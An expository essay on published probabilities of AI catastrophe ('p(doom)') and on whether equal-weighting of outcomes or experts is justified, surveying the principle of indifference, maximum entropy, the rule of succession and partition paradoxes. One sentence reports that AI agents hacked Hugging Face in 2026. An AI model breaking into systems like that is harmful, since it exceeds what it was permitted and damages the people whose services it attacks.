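# Indifference priors and split-the-difference reasoning in estimates of AI catastrophe

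## Published odds of AI catastrophe and two ways of weighting things equally

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, caused by artificial intelligence. None has ever happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have still published probabilities, ranging from nearly zero to nearly one. Such a figure is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term started among AI researchers and users of the internet forum LessWrong, possibly with a comment there in 2009, and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

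A person who meets figures this far apart and has no firm view can get to a number quickly in two ways. One is to treat the outcomes as equally likely, reasoning that catastrophe either happens or doesn't and nobody knows which, so the chance is 50%. The other is to treat the experts as equally credible, so that if one says 1% and another says 90%, the chance is about 45%. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so different kinds of evidence could show each answer to be wrong, but they are easy to confuse because the answers are so close.

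### The figure that reached a mass public

For years these numbers circulated mostly among people who work on AI or worry about it. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance that all humans die: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

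Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which reproduces the exchange, shows 40.2 million views for Hubinger's reply two days later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the views of Coxon's resignation post above 110 million that week, and The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reported 156 million by 16 September. Hubinger's claim was narrower than some of the alarm around it. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he called the risk from existing models "low" and said the danger lay in future systems that could improve themselves.

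Many people heard the 10% as they would hear an engineer's figure about an aircraft, as a summary of a body of evidence. Axios suggested that inside a lab, such a figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Used that way, it means that the speaker doesn't know and won't rule catastrophe out.

### What a probability for a one-off event expresses

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", in contrast to weather forecasts, which rest on physics and centuries of records. This description is roughly right, because a probability for an event that can happen only once expresses a credence rather than a frequency. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

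Credences are usually made concrete with bets. If a ticket pays £100 when some event occurs and nothing otherwise, a person whose credence in the event is 0.1 regards £10 as the fair price, and would think it a good buy for less or a good sale for more. A bookmaker would call this odds of 9 to 1 against. A bet can't illustrate a credence in human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay out or collect, but a comparison can. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a red ball on the first try from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red.

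A credence can have a clear meaning and still be badly founded, and credences about AI catastrophe are hard to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts, which was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This works poorly for human extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast if it came true. Tetlock is now part of a project that takes a less direct approach, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for AI-caused disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, and the largest would kill one person in ten worldwide. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked against events, but these results can't show whether accuracy about small disasters carries over to the largest ones.

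Shendruk is right that nobody has measured anything, but a credence is not a measurement. The objection has more force against the idea that one person's 10% should change what anybody else believes.

One more term matters, because much of the disagreement over AI comes down to it. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Probability theory fixes how the evidence should then change it:

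odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

In 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose two readers both judge that such a hack is twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. The reader who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 67% (2 to 1), and the reader who started at 1% (1 to 99) moves to about 2% (2 to 99). They remain 65 points apart even though they agree about the evidence. Starting from 1%, a reader would need seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength to pass 50%. Starting points matter less as evidence accumulates, but evidence about AI catastrophe is scarce, so estimates of its probability depend heavily on the prior.

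A prior usually reflects earlier evidence, which updated a still earlier prior. The first prior in this chain rests on no evidence. One proposal is to set it by assigning every possible outcome the same probability.

### Which events the number covers

Two people who agree about the risks can still quote different odds of "doom", because the word has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. "Catastrophe" also varies in meaning. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but still allow an eventual recovery. Their "existential" risks, from which humanity never regains its full potential, are much closer to AI catastrophe as defined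 above.

One person's estimate can more than double depending on how catastrophe is defined. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same ten years. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's quotations were picked to support a case that the risk is high, so they are a poor guide to average opinion, but they do give the wording of the estimates.

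Both of Christiano's figures are also conditional on powerful AI being built. Someone who accepts the 46% but thinks there is only a 50% chance of such AI being built this century should put the probability that it is built and the outcome follows at 0.46 × 0.5, or 23%. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about single figures in their supplement. Two people can have the same high p(doom) but would give very different advice if one thinks the world can't prevent the disaster and the other thinks it could but won't.

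Hubinger's time frame was "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened that to less than four years. Shendruk made the same mistake, perhaps because Coxon's post, which Hubinger was answering, referred to the end of the decade.

### The spread

Statements from 2025 and 2026 show the range. People at the low end often decline to give a number. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) gives no figure for LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is in the middle. He published an estimate in *TIME*, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

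| Who | When | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | October 2026 | none; "zero concerns" | human extinction | Forlini |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Zeteo |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), no time frame given | Scribner |
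| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | quoted September 2026 | 99.99% | p(doom), no time frame given | Scribner |

These people either volunteered a figure or gave one when a journalist asked, so they are not a representative sample. The median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The figures in the table also refer to different outcomes. Amodei's "really, really badly" is broader than Hubinger's death of all humans, and only Hubinger's figure has a deadline. Part of the spread would disappear if everyone used the same definition and date, but no definition would reconcile "zero concerns" with 99.99%.

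### Weighting outcomes and weighting people

Suppose two experts do agree on the definition and the deadline, but one puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 90%. A listener who gives equal weight to the two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, arrives at 50% whatever the experts say, while a listener who gives equal weight to the two experts arrives at the midpoint, 45.5%. These answers are close only because of the particular numbers. If the higher estimate were 3% instead of 90%, the midpoint would drop to 2%, but weighting the outcomes equally would still give 50%.

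The principle of indifference gives possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours none of them over the others. Using it to weight catastrophe and its absence equally assumes that nothing known favours either one. The experts' qualifications have no bearing on this assumption, but facts about AI can show it to be false. For example, it would fail if there were a method that reliably kept powerful systems under control, or if such systems had repeatedly escaped control.

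Weighting people equally assumes that the experts are about equally well informed and about equally likely to judge the question correctly. A listener who knows nothing about AI can have good grounds for believing this, much as a patient with no medical training can have good grounds to trust two surgeons of the same standing. Evidence against the assumption also concerns the experts themselves. For example, one may have a better forecasting record, have a financial stake in the answer, or have adopted the other's view.

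The two premises conflict. The 50–50 figure assumes there is no evidence either way, but then the experts have none, and there is no reason to give their figures weight. Their figures deserve weight only if they know something, which removes the reason for 50–50. So a listener can't support the 45% by adding that the odds are 50–50 anyway.

It also follows that equal reliability is not enough to justify averaging, since two people who know nothing are equally reliable. The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models", and Shendruk concludes that combining their numbers yields only "a single baseless number". If they are right, the 45% is unjustified. The objection doesn't apply to the 50%, which starts from the admission that nobody knows, though the 50% has other problems.

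In a common intermediate case, a listener gives two experts equal weight because they can't tell which is more reliable, without having compared them and found them equal. This applies the principle of indifference to experts instead of outcomes. It is a weaker basis than a comparison, and the result can change with the number of experts. If a third expert also says 1%, the equal-weight average falls from 45.5% to about 31%, even if that expert knows nothing that the first expert at 1% didn't know.

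People can also take others' views into account without averaging them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he knew many "very intelligent people" disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He took the disagreement as a reason to read the arguments rather than settle on a midpoint, and decided it was time to do so when he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

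Published figures seldom come with a derivation. In 2024 Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% over an undefined period and called it "a coin toss". That sounds like equal weight for two outcomes, but he also cited developers' current approach, which is evidence about the world. Irving also reached 50%. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he does not claim the figure is precise and stresses that several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain unresolved. A 50% estimate could come from indifference between outcomes, from averaging the two camps, or from weighing strong arguments that happen to balance, and the last of these does not reflect ignorance.

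How an estimate was derived matters when averaging it with others. Hinton, for example, has given a figure above 50% based on his own reading of the evidence and a lower one that allows for colleagues who disagree. Averaging the lower figure with those colleagues' figures counts their views twice.

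## The principle of indifference and the case for it

Mathematicians gave every possible outcome the same probability long before the rule had a settled name, because it let them calculate probabilities by counting cases.

### Laplace's version and Keynes's

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in French in 1814, the mathematician Laplace (1902) defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all possible cases. The cases must be equally possible, meaning "such as we may be equally undecided about". Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two only white, and that nobody knows which is which. The probability of drawing a black ball from C is 1/3. Someone who learns that A holds white balls is undecided only between B and C, so for that person the probability is 1/2. The contents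 of C have not changed, so the probability depends on what the person knows.

The answer depends on how the cases are listed. Jean d'Alembert, another French mathematician, calculated the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses by counting three cases: heads at once (which makes a second toss unnecessary), tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three include a head, so he put the chance at 2/3. Laplace objected that "heads at once" covers two cases, heads-heads and heads-tails, and is therefore twice as probable as either of the others. The correct answer is therefore 3/4.

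The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in chapter 4 of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), because he found the older name, "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason", clumsy. Under the principle, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, they are equally probable relative to that knowledge. Keynes then showed that the principle fails as stated. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour has no reason to prefer "this book is red" to "this book is not red", and so gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours add up to 3/2, which is more than the maximum of 1.

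Keynes kept the principle but restricted it to cases where the relevant evidence is symmetrical, so that whatever we know in favour of one alternative has a counterpart for the other. We have to judge which differences are relevant before applying the principle, because the principle doesn't determine this. The colour of the balls in an urn usually makes no difference to which one is drawn, but it matters a great deal if the black ones are iron, the white ones are tin and someone is drawing them with a magnet.

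Keynes also required the alternatives to be indivisible. The principle doesn't apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either one splits into two mutually exclusive possibilities of the same form as the original pair. "He lives in France" and "he lives in the British Isles" fail this test because the second splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland". D'Alembert's "heads at once" fails for the same reason. If we define "country" so that no country contains another, the principle applies to countries again.

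Keynes concluded that this condition rules out every case in which the alternatives are just a proposition and its denial, since a denial such as "not red" covers an indefinite number of other possibilities. So the form of the principle that Keynes defended never justifies assigning 50% to an event merely because it will either happen or not. Continuous quantities such as length are also a problem, because every range contains smaller ranges. The paradoxes of Joseph Bertrand and Bas van Fraassen rely on this.

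### Having no evidence and having balanced evidence

Equal credences can come from having no evidence or from having a lot of it. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone holding an odd-looking coin that they have never seen tossed might also say 50%. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but could reasonably change the second person's a lot, and a single probability for the next toss doesn't show this difference.

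Having no evidence at all is also rarer than it sounds. The nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of 1/2 to the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", choosing an adjective that nobody would understand. But Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession* that anyone who understands the words describing an event already knows something about it, and Jevons's readers did know what "coefficient" and "positive" mean. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to "a platythliptic coefficient is a perfect cube". If not, as seems likely, the 1/2 came from knowledge about signs and numbers.

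Some philosophers think ignorance shouldn't produce a definite probability at all. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, starts from the distinction between risk, where a person can assign odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. On this view, uncertainty is the default, and moving from uncertainty to risk is "a cognitive achievement" that indifference principles make trivially easy. George Boole made a similar point in the nineteenth century when he represented complete ignorance by the indeterminate form 0/0 rather than by 1/2. The modern version of this idea uses a range of probabilities.

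### Coins and dice

The principle gives 1/2 for heads and 1/6 for each face of a die, and centuries of gambling have confirmed these probabilities. But Laplace's own example was a large, thin coin with two "perfectly similar" faces, and a person who knows the faces are similar isn't ignorant about the coin. Likewise, manufacturers make dice symmetrical on purpose. The equal probabilities follow from knowing how the object works and from long experience of similar objects, so the principle's success with coins and dice doesn't support using it where such knowledge is missing.

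Knowing that a coin is fair is different from not knowing which way it is biased. Suppose a bent coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The probability of heads on the first toss is 50%, as with a fair coin. But the probability that the first two tosses match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

The bent coin supports the principle in one respect. Hardly anyone would dispute a 50% probability of heads on the first toss, and symmetry in the evidence explains this even though the coin is not physically symmetrical. Everything known about a possible lean towards heads is equally known about a lean towards tails. Johannes von Kries and others retreated to roughly this position in the nineteenth century. Zabell reports it as the "principle of cogent reason", which holds that alternatives are equally probable when we have knowledge about them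 and that knowledge is evenly distributed.

### White's argument from symmetry

Roger White defended the principle on such grounds in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). The argument can run as follows:

1. How confident a person should be in something depends on how well their evidence supports it.
2. If the evidence supports A no more than B, and B no more than A, it gives no basis for being more confident of either.
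3. So a person in that position should be equally confident of both.

White's main contribution was a reply to the paradoxes. He argued that the contradictions appear before anyone has assigned a probability, so the principle can't be what causes them. Keynes's example of the countries illustrates this. Suppose I have no more reason to think that a man lives in Great Britain than in France, and no more reason to think that he lives in the British Isles than in France. If evidential symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, I have no more reason to think that he lives in the British Isles than in Great Britain. That is absurd, because he might live in Ireland, so one of the original judgements of symmetry must have been wrong.

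The reply defends the principle but makes it somewhat less useful. If people can badly misjudge when their evidence is symmetrical, a rule that applies only when it is symmetrical may be true and still give them little guidance.

The step from "no more reason either way" to "equally confident" has a worse problem. It assumes that the evidence for any two propositions can be ranked, so that if neither has more support, they must be tied. A reader may have no more reason to believe that a certain bridge will need repairs within five years than that a certain novelist will win a major prize, and no less. The reader then learns that the bridge carries slightly more traffic than expected, which makes repairs a little more likely. If the two claims had been exactly level, this should break the tie, but the reader will probably still have no idea which is more likely, so they weren't level. Keynes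 thought that some probabilities are neither equal to, greater than nor less than each other, and he said that the principle would be plausible only if there were no such cases.

One can also reject the first premise by arguing that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one degree of confidence. That view is hard to reconcile with the principle of indifference.

### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule in 1957, using a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

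H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of a set of probabilities is zero when one outcome is certain, and it rises as the probabilities spread out. The argument for maximising entropy is that a person's probabilities should reflect what they know and assume nothing more. On this view, entropy measures how little a set of probabilities assumes, so the person should choose the set with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts.

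Take a spinner that can stop at 1, 2 or 3. With no further information, entropy is highest when each number has probability 1/3, which is the principle of indifference again. Suppose the only other thing known is that the long-run average is 2.5. Many sets of probabilities give that average, and the method picks one of them (entropies here use logarithms to base 2):

| What is known | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Entropy |
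|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 (highest possible) |
| Average is 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Average is 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Average is 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 1.30 (highest possible) |

The method is a real advance on the older rule, which cannot be applied when partial knowledge favours some outcomes over others. It is weaker as a justification for equal credences, because anyone who doubts that an even spread assumes the least will also doubt the second step of the argument, which amounts to the same claim. Which spread assumes the least also depends on how we list the outcomes. If the spinner has a red 3 and a blue 3, and we list them separately, the method with no further information gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and the probability of a 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

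### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy and caution

A more recent argument doesn't start from evidence or information. Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, asks which credences would keep a person without evidence from being too badly wrong. For two outcomes, the argument needs these premises:

1. What matters about a credence is how close it comes to the truth, and the Brier score measures how far it falls short.
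2. A person with no evidence should choose the credence whose worst possible score is the least bad.
3. For two outcomes, that credence is 1/2.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of x therefore gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. At x = 0.7, these penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. Any x above 1/2 gets a penalty of more than 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, and any x below 1/2 gets one if it does. A credence of 1/2 has the smallest worst-case penalty, because its penalty is exactly 0.25 either way.

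So the third premise is arithmetic. The second needs defending because it requires extreme caution. A person who says 50% to everything will always score exactly 0.25. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain why avoiding the worst score should matter so much more than a chance of being nearly right.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pettigrew's later book, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, lists the ingredients of this approach as a scoring rule, a credence function and a decision rule. A small change to the decision rule is enough to undo the case for the midpoint. Suppose someone judges each credence by a weighted average of its best and worst scores, with 70% of the weight on the best, where lower scores are better. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25, while 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. By symmetry, 0.3 also scores 0.21, so this person should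 leave the midpoint and may choose either 0.7 or 0.3.

Williamson (2018) makes a parallel argument from practical consequences, showing that a person who wants to minimise their worst-case expected loss should satisfy the principle. This will persuade people who already want to guard against the worst case, but it doesn't give others a reason to adopt that goal.

### The rule of succession

The principle's most famous result gives the probability that a repeatable event will happen on the next trial, given that it has happened s times in n trials.

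Let p be the unknown frequency with which the event happens in the long run, and suppose that the trials are independent once p is fixed. Treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. This is a uniform prior, and it is where the principle of indifference enters. If p were known, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and n − s failures would be pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. To get the probability of another success, average over all values of p, weighting each by how well it fits what has happened:

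P(success next) = ∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A standard result gives the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ from 0 to 1 as a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)!, the bottom one is s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!, and nearly everything cancels:

P(success next) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule gives a probability of success of 1/2 before any trials, 2/3 after one success, and 1/12 after ten failures in a row. Of the two coins described earlier, the untossed coin's probability of heads rises from 50% to 11/12, or about 92%, after ten heads in a row. The same ten heads raise the probability for the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses only to 511/1,012, or about 50.5%.

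Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds on the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1, based only on the number of past sunrises. In his next sentence, he said the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Later writers who mocked the figure often left that sentence out.

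The uniform prior is also less neutral than it appears. Zabell calculates that the same reasoning gives a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. This is because N trials have N + 1 possible numbers of successes, and the uniform prior makes each equally likely, so success in every trial starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1). For large N, a prior meant to express ignorance therefore makes it nearly certain that no law holds without exception.

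### Can someone who starts out indifferent learn anything?

The rule of succession spreads credence evenly over frequencies. One could just as well spread credence evenly over the individual sequences, with very different consequences.

An urn holds three balls, each either white or black, and we draw them one at a time without putting them back. If each of the eight possible color sequences has probability 1/8, then after two white draws, white-white-white and white-white-black are still equally likely, so the third ball has a 50% chance of being white, the same as before any draws. If we instead give equal probability to the four possible numbers of white balls, 0 to 3, then white-white-white has probability 1/4. Having exactly two white balls also has probability 1/4, but this is split equally among three orders, so white-white-black has probability 1/12. After two white draws, the third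 ball is then white with probability 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4, which matches the rule of succession.

Keynes thought that only the even spread over sequences was legitimate, because "two white balls" can come about in more ways than "three white balls", so the two shouldn't get equal probability. He accepted that draws would then carry no information about the balls left in the urn. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, treats this kind of result as a reason to reject Pettigrew's extreme caution, since credences set that way make it impossible to learn from experience. That seems right, because it isn't cautious in any ordinary sense to start from credences on which a million sunrises are no evidence that the sun will rise again.

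A defender can choose the even spread over frequencies and keep the ability to learn, but the principle doesn't require that choice. The reason to choose it is the expectation that the future will resemble the past, which is a substantive belief about the world. In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz accepts that a rational person starts out favouring some possibilities, expecting observed patterns to continue and witnesses to tell the truth, though probably no exact strength for these expectations is uniquely rational.

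### What subjective Bayesians use instead

Subjective Bayesians do not require a single correct prior. They require only that a person's credences obey the laws of probability and be updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. On this view, assigning equal probabilities is a judgment that the person makes. Zabell writes that alternatives are equally probable "when we judge them to be so".

For repeated events, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti replaced the principle with a judgement he called exchangeability. A person judges a series of trials exchangeable if they think its probability depends only on the number of successes, not their order. In draws from an urn, for example, white-white-black would be as probable as black-white-white. This is also a judgement of equal probability, but it concerns a particular process, and someone who suspects that the urn's keeper is adding balls can decline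 to make it. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must reason as if there were an unknown long-run frequency, with a prior over its possible values whose shape they are free to choose.

One family of priors generalises the rule of succession to (s + k)/(n + 2k), where s is the number of successes in n trials. The English logician W. E. Johnson published a version for any number of outcomes. Setting k = 1 gives the original rule. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the version with k = 1/2, which follows from a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed and that is also arguably uninformative. After ten successes in ten trials, the probability of another success is 92% under the original rule, 95% under Jeffreys's and 67% with k = 10. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, all three probabilities are between 89% and 90%.

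This theorem is de Finetti's answer to the worry that subjective priors make everything arbitrary. People with different priors who rule nothing out in advance come to agree once they have watched the same process for long enough. The theorem doesn't assure such agreement about an event with few or no precedents, and subjective Bayesianism has no further rule for choosing between coherent priors.

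## How the way possibilities are divided changes the answer

Keynes's example of a book of unknown colour is a problem for the principle of indifference even when the probabilities add up to 1, because two people with the same evidence can apply the principle and get different answers. Suppose both know that the book is red, blue or green. One lists the possibilities as "red" and "not red" and gives red a probability of 1/2. The other lists the three colours and gives red 1/3.

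Each list is a partition, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover everything that could happen. Partition dependence occurs when a probability changes only because the same possibilities are divided differently. The principle of indifference allows this because it requires equal credence in each possibility within a partition but provides no way to choose the partition.

Some partitions are plainly worse than others. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. There are 52 possible cards, so the four of clubs has a probability of 1/52. Dividing the possibilities into a three, a four or something else gives a four a probability of 1/3, and dividing fours into clubs and non-clubs then gives the four of clubs 1/6, but hardly anyone would defend that answer. Dependence on the partition is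 a serious objection only where several partitions look equally natural, and continuous quantities provide many such cases.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example in 1989, and Smithson retells it in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. A factory makes cubes of various sizes, and we know only that their sides are at most 2 feet long. What is the probability that the next cube has sides of at most 1 foot?

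With a continuous quantity, the principle of indifference becomes a uniform distribution, which gives equal credence to ranges of equal width. The answer then depends on which quantity we treat this way:

| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Range for sides up to 1 foot | Probability | Side length with half the credence below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 feet | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 feet |
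| Area of a face | 0 to 4 square feet | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1.41 feet |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cubic feet | 0 to 1 | 1/8 | 1.59 feet |

The length of a side determines the area and the volume, so anyone who is ignorant of one is ignorant of all three. But squaring a number stretches the upper part of the range more than the lower part, so a distribution can't be uniform over both length and area. Someone who spreads credence evenly over areas because they have no opinion about area ends up with a definite opinion about length, since they have to think a side between 1.5 and 2 feet is seven times as probable as a side under half a foot.

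### Bertrand's chord, and wine and water

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a more famous puzzle in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, goes through the three classic answers:

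- Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every position of the other end as equally likely. The chord is longer if its other end lands on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.
- Treat every distance between the chord and the centre of the circle as equally likely. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre and any closer chord is longer, so the probability is 1/2.
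- Treat every point inside the circle as equally likely to be the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if its midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

As in the cube factory, the answers differ because 1/2 comes from an even spread over a distance and 1/4 from an even spread over an area. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the puzzle as a proof that relabelling events doesn't always preserve their probabilities. On that reading, the mathematics contains no contradiction, and the puzzle is a problem only for someone who expected ignorance alone to determine an answer.

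Richard von Mises's puzzle about wine and water is harder to resolve than the cube example, where one might argue that length is more fundamental than volume. In the version in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), a glass holds a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. An even spread over the water-to-wine ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is at least as much wine as water, while an even spread over the wine-to-water ratio gives 2/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so any argument for using one ratio applies equally to the other.

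### The risk per year and the risk per century

Suppose someone claims to know nothing about the risk of AI catastrophe over the next 100 years and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average of those values is 50%, so their credence that a catastrophe will happen is also 50%.

Now suppose they think about the risk per year instead. They assume that it stays constant at some unknown value r, and they treat every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of getting through 100 years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. Averaging over all values of r gives

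∫ (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ dr = 1/101, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Their credence in a catastrophe within the century is therefore 1 − 1/101, or about 99%. The calculation is the one behind the rule of succession, with 100 safe years taking the place of a run of successes. For a century divided into n equal periods, the result is n/(n + 1):

| Period whose risk gets a uniform prior | Periods in a century | Credence in catastrophe within the century |
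|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 | 50% |
| Decade | 10 | 90.9% |
| Year | 100 | 99.0% |
| Month | 1,200 | 99.9% |

Nobody would hold the annual prior on reflection, because it gives 50% credence to an annual risk above 50%. The century prior isn't neutral about annual risk either, since it puts half its credence on annual risks below 0.7%. Many people will find that more sensible, and they may be right, but they find it so only because they already have a view about how dangerous a typical year is.

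### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

Keynes's requirement that the alternatives be indivisible resolves the playing card example. The 52 cards are the right alternatives because "something else" can be divided into individual cards, which can't be divided further in any way that matters. The requirement also resolves the book example, provided that red, blue and green each count as one colour and shades such as scarlet and crimson aren't counted separately.

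Lengths and areas have no such bottom level. We could stop at steps of a tenth of a foot or, equally well, a tenth of a square foot, and the cube factory's conflicting answers would return.

Even where a finest partition exists, spreading credence evenly over it can make learning impossible, as with the balls drawn from an urn. In an example from Schwarz, we have seen 100 of 1,000 ravens, all black, and the other 900 may each be black or white. Spreading credence evenly over the possible color combinations of those 900 gives a probability of only (1/2)⁹⁰⁰ that all the ravens are black. So Keynes's condition settles finite puzzles in which someone has lumped cases together, but not continuous ones, and it gives bad results for populations we study by sampling.

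### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Edwin Jaynes, who proposed the maximum entropy rule, thought that Bertrand's question had a single right answer. Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that because Bertrand never specified the circle's size or position, the answer must stay the same if someone moves the circle a little or changes its size.

If someone tosses long straws onto a floor from too far away to aim at a circle drawn on it, moving the circle an inch to the left shouldn't change the pattern of chords the straws make. Jaynes proved that only one distribution of chord midpoints meets this requirement, with a density proportional to 1/r at distance r from the centre. The ring of points at that distance has a length proportional to r, so the two factors cancel, every distance is equally likely, and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler then threw straws at a circle, and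 the results agreed. According to a letter in Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox*, there were 128 hits.

Shackel argues that the experiment, though good evidence about straws, isn't evidence about Bertrand's question. A straw can cross many possible circles at once, so a chord in one circle comes with a matching chord in a neighbouring one. Bertrand asked about a chord in a circle and didn't link it to chords in other circles. Jaynes added that link and so replaced the general question with a narrower one.

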